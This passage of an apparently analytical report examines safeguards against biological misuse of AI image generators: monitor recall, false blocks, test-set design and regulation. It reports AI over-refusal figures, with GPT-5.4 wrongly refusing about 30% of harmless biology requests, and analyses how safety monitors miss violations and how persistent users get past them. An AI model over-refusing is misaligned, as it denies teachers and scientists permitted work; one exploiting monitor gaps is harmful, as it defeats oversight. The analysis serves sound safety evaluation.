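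| Reasoning monitor, hard cases | July 2025 | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 system, biology overall | July 2026 | 94.8% | Unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 system, biology prompts | July 2026 | 87.7% | Unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 system, biology responses | July 2026 | 89.7% | Unpublished |

The two 2025 rows come from very different tests. OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, then measured it on a sample meant to resemble live traffic. The sample's biology labels were synthetic, so any errors in them would affect the scores. The reasoning monitor's test set was harder and included attacks that an earlier version had missed, as well as cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Its recall in ordinary use was therefore probably higher than the 83.8% measured.

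The 94.8% figure from 2026 covers the whole system on a different set of examples, so the rise doesn't measure progress. OpenAI drew that set from borderline or plausibly high-risk live traffic, conversations its investigators chose, and synthetic examples. It found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. In a separate early test, red teamers attempted six new tasks that OpenAI had developed while preparing for more dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts.

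"Comparable" could therefore mean quite different things. At 83.8% recall, a monitor would miss about 125 of 772 violating images, and at 94.8% it would miss about 40. The difficulty of the images also matters, because matching a text score from a deliberately hard test would be impressive if the images were equally hard but much less so if they were obvious violations.

The text systems may also have changed between the two image releases, so when OpenAI called the image monitor "comparable" again in September, it may have been comparing it with a different text system than in April. GPT-5.6 kept the two tiers, but OpenAI added activation classifiers to two of its three models. These detect patterns in a model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce harmful content, and they can pause the answer while another check runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published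 five days before Images 2.5, has its own section on misuse monitoring.

### Tests of the whole image service

OpenAI gives much more detail about its general safety tests, which use prompts designed to produce violating pictures of any kind. For Images 2.0, OpenAI measured the check of the prompt and the safety monitor's check of the picture separately. The table gives the results for standard mode, which OpenAI also calls instant mode, and for thinking mode.

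| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the picture check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

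Combined recall was almost nine points lower in thinking mode, yet the share of safe outcomes was the same. This is possible because safe outcomes also include pictures that were harmless to begin with. If *v* is the share of generated pictures that violate the policy and *r* is combined recall, then:

safe outcomes = 1 − *v*(1 − *r*)

In instant mode, 22.0% of pictures violated the rules and the checks missed 3.9% of those, so about 0.9% of all pictures were violating and got through. In thinking mode, the checks missed a larger share of violating pictures (12.5%), but safe-completions training had reduced violating pictures to 6.7% of the total, so the share that got through was similar, at about 0.8% of all pictures.

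The same training may also explain the lower recall, since it probably removed the most obvious violations and left subtler ones for the checks to find. Recall fell most for the prompt check, which fits this explanation because a request that looks harmless can produce a violating image.

For a biological policy, recall deserves as much attention as the share of safe outcomes, because once someone gets around the generator's training, only the checks are left to stop violating images. OpenAI doesn't say which mode produced the 772 biological images. If they came from instant mode, the monitor might do worse on violating images from thinking mode, as it did in the general test.

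The scores are also modest evidence for having different models perform the two checks. In instant mode, 3.9% of the violating pictures got past both image layers, compared with about 2.9% if the layers had missed pictures independently, so each layer caught most of what the other missed. The GPT-5.6 text checks seem to miss more of the same conversations. Their overall recall is higher than recall on prompts or responses, so it presumably counts a conversation as caught if either check flags it. If so, and if both scores cover the same conversations, independent misses would have left 1.3% undetected, but the system missed 5.2%. One plausible reason is that the text system uses the same kind of monitor for prompts and responses, while Images 2.0 used separate classifiers for prompts.

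The automated grader judged each picture ten times, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the grader and the monitor both miss a harmful picture, the test counts it as harmless and recall doesn't reflect the miss. This risk is greater for laboratory diagrams than for violent scenes, so biological images need expert labels.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported that 1.09% of prompts for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare led to an unsafe picture reaching the user, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences could be due to chance, and the Images 2.6 rates did not differ significantly from those for Images 2.5. The prompts were all written to cause violations, so ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe pictures.

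None of the tests gives a separate result for biological misuse. A biological category as small as some in the Images 2.5 tests could reveal a serious weakness but couldn't show that failures were rare. For extremism, OpenAI reports that 0.00% of prompts led to an unsafe picture with either new model. The percentages in that category fit a set of just 39 prompts. If that number is right, a true failure rate as high as 7% could still produce no failures. Wrongdoing had the highest failure rate for the new models. Its percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, with seven failures for Sunburst, eight for Flare and six for Images 2.0.

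A fixed set of prompts can also miss methods that nobody has tried yet. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard told the BBC that ChatGPT could be made to produce sexualised and violent images, and OpenAI said it had taken action, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

### OpenAI's "near perfection" standard

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, set a standard far above any of these scores. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* reports him saying that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000" performance would be sufficient for biological misuse, and that "near perfection" was needed.

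Heidecke's standard seems to apply to the whole system, including the review of accounts, because he also said that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly find harmful uses that escape automated detection and prevent the harm. Comparing the standard with the monitor's recall alone would therefore be unfair.

The monitor's recall shows why the two parts have to work together. At 83.8% recall, a violating picture has a 16.2% chance of getting through. If attempts are independent, someone who produces four violating pictures has a 51% chance of receiving at least one, and someone who produces ten has an 83% chance, so the monitor is a weak barrier against a persistent user. But the chance that it misses all ten is about one in 80 million, so it is a very good alarm, provided that someone acts on it before the user has what they need.

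Real attempts aren't independent, which makes the alarm less effective. If the monitor can't recognize one type of equipment drawing, it may miss all ten versions. Average recall doesn't show this kind of gap, so testers should also report recall for each type of picture.

A test on 772 images can't show that the monitor is nearly perfect. Even if the monitor caught every one, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.39%, or about one in 260. To rule out a miss rate above one in 100,000, it would have to catch every one of about 300,000 violating images. Nobody is likely to build such a set, and it would be dangerous to keep. Confidence at that level has to come from several safeguards that fail in different ways.

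### False blocks among 4 billion images a week

OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, according to Mediasat and CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). At this volume, even a tiny false-block rate affects many people. The following example uses assumed rates, since OpenAI has published neither the number of biological violations nor the false-block rate:

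- 400 of the 4 billion images violate the biological policy, or one in 10 million.
- The monitor has a recall of 84%, so it catches 336 of them and misses 64.
- It wrongly blocks one harmless image in 100,000, which comes to about 40,000 false blocks.

Precision in this example is 0.8%. Of every 120 blocked images, about 119 are harmless, even though the monitor classifies more than 99.99% of images correctly. Precision is low because violations are rare, and it rises quickly if they are more common.

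| Violations a week | Caught | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 336 | 40,000 | 0.8% |
| 4,000 | 3,360 | 40,000 | 7.7% |
| 40,000 | 33,600 | 40,000 | 45.7% |

Readers can't apply the text monitor's 64.7% precision to live image traffic, because that figure came from a test set full of difficult and dangerous cases. To reach the same precision with 400 violations a week, the monitor could make only about 183 false blocks a week, or one in every 22 million images.

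The number of false blocks depends heavily on the assumed rate, and the true rate could be much lower. A fast filter that recognises ordinary photographs and cartoons would remove most of the traffic before the closer check. The remaining mistakes would then fall mostly on pictures about biology.

### The cost to teachers and scientists

Suppose one image in 1,000 is about biology, or 4 million a week, and all 40,000 false blocks are of these images. The false-block rate for biology images is then 1%, a thousand times the average for the service. A teacher who makes 30 biology diagrams in a term would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block. A virologist would probably have a higher chance, because more of their images resemble the forbidden ones.

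OpenAI's text safeguards can also be too cautious. Sixteen testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety red-teamed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI and flagged 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in safe conversations about biology. These cases don't establish how often over-refusal happens, because the testers were looking for dangerous answers and reported overly cautious ones along the way.

Better evidence comes from tests of how often OpenAI's text models answer harmless biology requests. The table combines OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5 series and for Astra. Higher is better in every column.

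| Model | Severe requests: safe response | Dual-use requests: safe response | Harmless requests: no over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests, twice as many as its predecessor. The next two models wrongly refused far fewer but were slightly less safe. So there was a trade-off, but Astra was the safest of the five and wrongly refused only about 2% of harmless requests, which suggests that better training can ease the trade-off.

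These are OpenAI's own figures, and they cover only what the model does before the monitor intervenes. The monitor may still wrongly block a good answer. The figures also concern text, and the image cards include no equivalent for biology, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the image monitor is closer to GPT-5.4 or to Astra. The editing benchmark by Yang and colleagues is a reason for concern, because both systems it tested refused harmless edits at least three times as often when the picture was of a sensitive subject.

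OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse can also hinder legitimate users. As a partial remedy, OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Neither the Images 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card describes anything similar for images.

In the volume example, the monitor makes about 119 false blocks for each violation it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows a block. If a false block takes a few minutes of a teacher's time, the ratio is reasonable in exchange for making a biological attack harder, though less so if most of the caught pictures would have been useless to an attacker. The same ratio would be indefensible as a basis for suspending accounts, which requires much higher precision.

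### A checklist for a credible test set

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its monitor can meet most of these conditions without publishing any dangerous image:

- State the number of violating and harmless images separately, and give recall, precision and the false-block rate with margins of error. To estimate a recall of about 84% to within one point, the set needs roughly 5,200 violating images.
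- Choose harmless images that resemble forbidden ones, such as textbook diagrams, public-health posters, film props and ordinary laboratory photographs.
- Measure false blocks on a large random sample of live traffic as well. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless images with no false blocks. Experts need to inspect only the pictures that the monitor blocks.
- Have at least two qualified experts label each difficult image independently, and report how often they agree. Include people who know toxins and chemistry as well as people who know viruses.
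- Report uploads, edits, single pictures, sets and animations separately, and test both standard and thinking mode. For edits, give the monitor the original picture and the instruction together.
- Keep the test images out of the monitor's training data. Add pictures that earlier versions missed, but report them separately, because a set made up of old failures will understate ordinary performance.
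- Use the same settings as the live service, and report each check alone as well as the combined result.
- Repeat the test whenever the generator, the monitor or the policy changes. Keep part of the set fixed so that scores remain comparable between versions.
- Let an independent body with secure access run the test and confirm the scores. The UK AI Security Institute's privileged access to OpenAI's text safeguards is a precedent.

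## What other developers do and what the law requires

OpenAI has tested its image models directly for biological risk but has published few numbers. Google reports a safety finding for a text model and infers from it that its image model is also safe.

### Google's inference from text models

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Version 3.0 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

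Google has applied the framework to image models in three model cards: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026).

| Image model and card date | Built on | Text model tested | Google's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | The text model reached no critical level |
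| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The image model probably performs similarly to a text model that reached no critical level |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The image model is less capable than that text model |

The inference is reasonable for risks that depend on a model's knowledge. If a strong text model can't give dangerous help, a less capable image model related to it probably can't either. The argument is weaker for Flash Image, because "similar" capability leaves no margin if the text model was only just below a threshold. Google refers to assessments that compared the image models with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it doesn't publish them in the cards.

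The inference doesn't cover presentation, which OpenAI's infographic review did assess in April. Google has published no equivalent for biology.

OpenAI couldn't have used Google's argument because it had treated its leading text models as High in biology since July 2025, so inferring an image model's risk from those models would have suggested danger. Google may soon have the same difficulty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google could not rule out that its newest flagship text model had reached various thresholds. He doesn't specify which ones in his summary, but knowing that an image model is less capable than the flagship is not reassuring if the flagship itself may have crossed the relevant threshold.

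Google measures how accurate its infographics are, but not for dangerous subjects. In the February model card, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1,074 for factual infographics, and 1,114 with reasoning and web search turned on. OpenAI's older GPT-Image 1.5 scored 985. These are Elo ratings, based on side-by-side comparisons. If Google used the standard formula, the 129-point gap between 1,114 and 985 means Gemini would win about 68% of the time. Experts also rated the model's pictures on subject-based educational tasks. Google could ask biosecurity specialists to do the same with a private set of prompts.

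Google released its newest image model, Nano Banana 2.1, in October 2026. Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reports that it runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the June argument about Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't automatically apply to it. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind says it recently strengthened its frontier safety mitigations but doesn't detail what changed for images. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google rates the new model at 1,048 for infographics, against 961 for its predecessor. The model still renders small lettering and long paragraphs badly, which for now limits its ability to produce page-long illustrated instructions, as inaccuracy once limited DALL·E 3.

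### Google's content rules and filters

Google's image cards list the harmful content it tries to prevent, including "dangerous content" such as instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm. Like OpenAI's general ban on weapons instructions, this category covers the obvious cases but leaves unclear whether dual-use diagrams are allowed. The cards don't mention biology or set separate rules for uploads and outputs.

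Google's safeguards for these models include filtering the training data, safety training and filters in the product. Google publishes little about how well they work on images. For the text model underneath Flash-Lite Image, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports an automated "Image to Text Safety" result of −21.7% relative to an earlier model. That result covers Google's general policies and applies to reading images, not generating them. Without the earlier model's rate, readers can't calculate how many violations got through.

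The checks are easier to follow for Imagen, an older family of image generators that Google sells to developers. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes filters on prompts, uploaded images and generated images. Each blocked item gets a code showing why it was blocked, and the "Dangerous content" code applies only to prompts. The codes for generated images cover violence, hate and sexual content, along with "Prohibited content" and "Other".

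Imagen may check its output for dangerous instructions. Either of the last two codes could cover them, and Google Cloud keeps the scores from some of its sensitive filters private. But a customer can't confirm from the documentation that a biological diagram would trigger a filter. By default, the service also omits blocked pictures from the results without explanation, although developers can ask for the reasons.

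Google's video models have a similar gap. Gemini Omni Flash accepts uploaded pictures and edits video through conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes red teaming, production filters and watermarks, but gives no result under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google held back the ability to change what people say in a video while it works out how to offer it safely, which suggests it was more worried about deception than about illustrated procedures.

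### xAI, Meta and Microsoft

xAI offers an unusually clear case of a test that a developer did not do. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reports several tests of biological and chemical knowledge and states that it used only text questions. With safeguards removed, the model scored 54.5% on the text portion of the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own expertise, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the original test also included pictures.

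The card doesn't cover xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine. In Google's June comparison, Grok Imagine Image Pro scored 1,018 on visual design, about level with Gemini 3 Pro Image at 1,009, so the evidence isn't missing because the product is weak.

xAI does have filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, and it deploys them "across all product surfaces". That presumably includes image prompts. But the card describes only input filters, with no check on finished pictures. xAI also trains the model to refuse when a user shows clear intent to cause harm. OpenAI's high-risk class applies whatever the stated purpose, which suits diagrams better, because most requests for a diagram include no motive at all.

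Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 covers a model that takes images as input but produces only text. Meta says it used expert-designed evaluations to test whether the model could help with chemical or biological weapons, but the card gives no scores and doesn't specify whether the tests included images. Meta's usage policy for the model bans work on such weapons in any format. The card is old and doesn't cover any Meta product that generates images.

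24tv.ua's *Нове покоління Nano Banana усуває найбільшу проблему* ranks Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 second in the world among image models, behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft tracks chemical and biological weapons among other severe risks, but the framework is company-wide and isn't evidence that anyone tested this particular model.

In the table below, "not done" means the developer has said it did not run the test. "Not published" means the documents give no result, though a private test may exist.

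| Developer | Image model tested for biological or chemical risk? | Rules for image inputs and outputs | Checks described | Biological results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 and 2.5 | Yes | Biological policy covers both | Refusals, input and output monitor, account review | Conclusions without scores |
| Google, Gemini image models to June 2026 | Not published; cards rely on text models | General policy on dangerous content | Data filtering, safety training, product filters | Text model only |
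| Google, Imagen | Not published | General filters cover both | Prompt, upload and output filters | Not published |
| xAI | Picture questions not done for Grok 4 Fast; generator test not published | Not published for images | Refusals and input filters | Text scores |
| Meta, Llama 4 (text output only) | Chemical and biological tests done; use of pictures not published | General usage policy | Safety training, optional Llama Guard | Not published |
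| Microsoft, MAI-Image-2.6 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 [dev] | Not published | Filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content | Data filtering, further training, supplied filters | Not published |

### General image-moderation tools

Most off-the-shelf moderation tools were designed to find sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a small company that builds an app on someone else's image model may not be able to rely on one to catch biological misuse. The company also has to read the tool's documentation closely, because a category may apply to text but not to pictures.

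| Tool | Weapons instructions in text | Weapons instructions in images | Names biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Yes, under "illicit" categories | No | No |
| ShieldGemma 2 (Google) | Not a text classifier | Yes, under "dangerous content" | No; examples include firearms and explosives |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Yes | Yes, for pictures in a user's prompt | Yes |
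| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | No separate category | No separate category | No |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that scores content by category. It accepts pictures, but only the categories for self-harm, violence and adult sexual content apply to them. If a developer submits a picture alone, the endpoint returns a score of zero for the "illicit" categories. A careless developer could mistake that zero for a clean result, although the endpoint never checked the picture for illicit content. Developers can partly fix this by extracting any words in the picture and submitting them as text.

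ShieldGemma 2 is a downloadable model that checks whether an image breaks a given policy. Its definition of dangerous content includes images that help someone build weapons, which is closer to what a biological policy should cover. But a model trained on firearms and explosives may not recognise a hazardous laboratory workflow.

Llama Guard 4 has the most relevant category, "indiscriminate weapons", which covers chemical and biological weapons by name. Meta built it to check conversations with models that read text and images and reply in text, so it suits uploaded images better than generated ones. An operator could submit a generated image as if a user had uploaded it, but should test this on labelled examples first.

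None of these tools has a category for high-risk dual-use content, so a vaccine protocol drawn as a chart could pass all four even if each worked as designed. They are a reasonable first layer for an app whose image supplier already enforces biological rules, but an operator that runs its own powerful model needs a monitor built for biology.

### When the weights are open

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run the model on their own computer. In its guide to safeguards against biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, separates safeguards inside the model, such as safety training, from those in the surrounding system, such as monitors. The developer of an open-weights model can't enforce the second kind, because whoever runs the model decides whether to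 use a monitor, and there is no account to suspend. The downloadable Qwen editor that Yang and colleagues tested, for instance, blocked none of their requests.

Some protections remain, and they vary a lot in strength:

- **Training-data filtering.** A model can't easily reproduce what it never learned, so this is the most durable protection. It can still fail. Chan and colleagues describe how the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, and how other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training.
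- **Safety training.** This changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can undo it, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.
- **Licence terms.** Black Forest Labs requires users of FLUX.2 [dev] to apply filters or review outputs by hand. Alibaba released Qwen-Image under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. Licence terms influence businesses that fear a lawsuit, but are unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.
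- **Hosting rules.** A website can remove a model or require filters on the version it runs. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Filtering training data works differently for image generators than for DNA models. An image generator that was not trained on laboratory protocols can still draw one if the user types in every step, but then the user already has the information and the picture adds only layout. The greater concern is a generator that supplies the steps itself, or a system in which an unrestricted text model writes the steps for the generator to draw. Filtering the generator's training data would do little to prevent the second case.

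For now, open image models also seem to be weaker at the relevant kind of picture. In Google's June comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan v3, whose weights are public, scored 704 on visual design, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1,150 at its low-quality setting. Google ran the test itself, and visual design isn't the same as scientific accuracy, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in ability. The gap gives policymakers some time, but they can't rely on it permanently.

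Open-source AI tools for biology pose a greater risk than open image-model weights because they can contribute directly to biological design, whereas an image generator mostly presents information. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 advanced AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### Industry guidance

The Frontier Model Forum wrote its guide mainly for language models and doesn't recommend a particular combination of safeguards. Much of it still applies to images. For instance, a developer could use staged release to give a new editing feature to a small, closely monitored group before opening it to everyone.

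Two experimental ideas in the guide are poorly suited to image tools. One is to train a model on false but plausible information about dangerous procedures. The other is to secretly slow down a suspected attacker or give them useless answers. The Forum warns that either could mislead legitimate researchers. The danger is greater with images, because someone could print a wrong diagram and pin it to a laboratory wall.

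### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and it names four risks that developers must always consider. One is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Signatories must assess this risk, evaluate the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, put safeguards in place and report serious incidents. The definition is based on the effect of the help, so a diagram counts as much as a paragraph. But the code doesn't specifically require signatories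 to test pictures.

Whether a standalone image generator falls within the chapter depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A large image generator can therefore qualify, and its developer then has duties on documentation and copyright. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, so the developer of an image generator between the two thresholds would usually have no specific duty to assess biological risk.

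The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the higher level. Under the Act, it must consider the model's input and output modalities, such as text-to-image. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

The code also permits a lighter assessment when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Google's reasoning about its image models is similar, although its cards don't cite the provision. One condition is that there is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk. An obvious difference between an image generator and the text model is the ability to draw. A developer that relied on the provision should have to explain why drawing doesn't increase the risk, which is harder to do after OpenAI's April finding.

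### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

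The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon, if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so an accurate infographic that only repeats a textbook would not count.

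The law's only reference to modality is a minor requirement that developers state which kinds of output a frontier model supports. Developers don't have to assess each kind separately, so a company could disclose that its model produces images but base its entire biological assessment on text.

The California law probably doesn't cover a standalone image generator, because it applies only to general foundation models trained with very large amounts of computation. It may cover a generator built from a frontier text model, because the computation used to train the original model counts towards the threshold and the reporting duty extends to substantially modified versions. Adding image generation might qualify as a substantial modification, but the law doesn't settle the point.

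New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Like California's law, it regulates developers by the scale of their models, not by the type of output. Two companies whose services produce the same hazardous diagram could therefore have different legal duties if one built its image generator into a frontier language model and the other trained a smaller model that only makes images.
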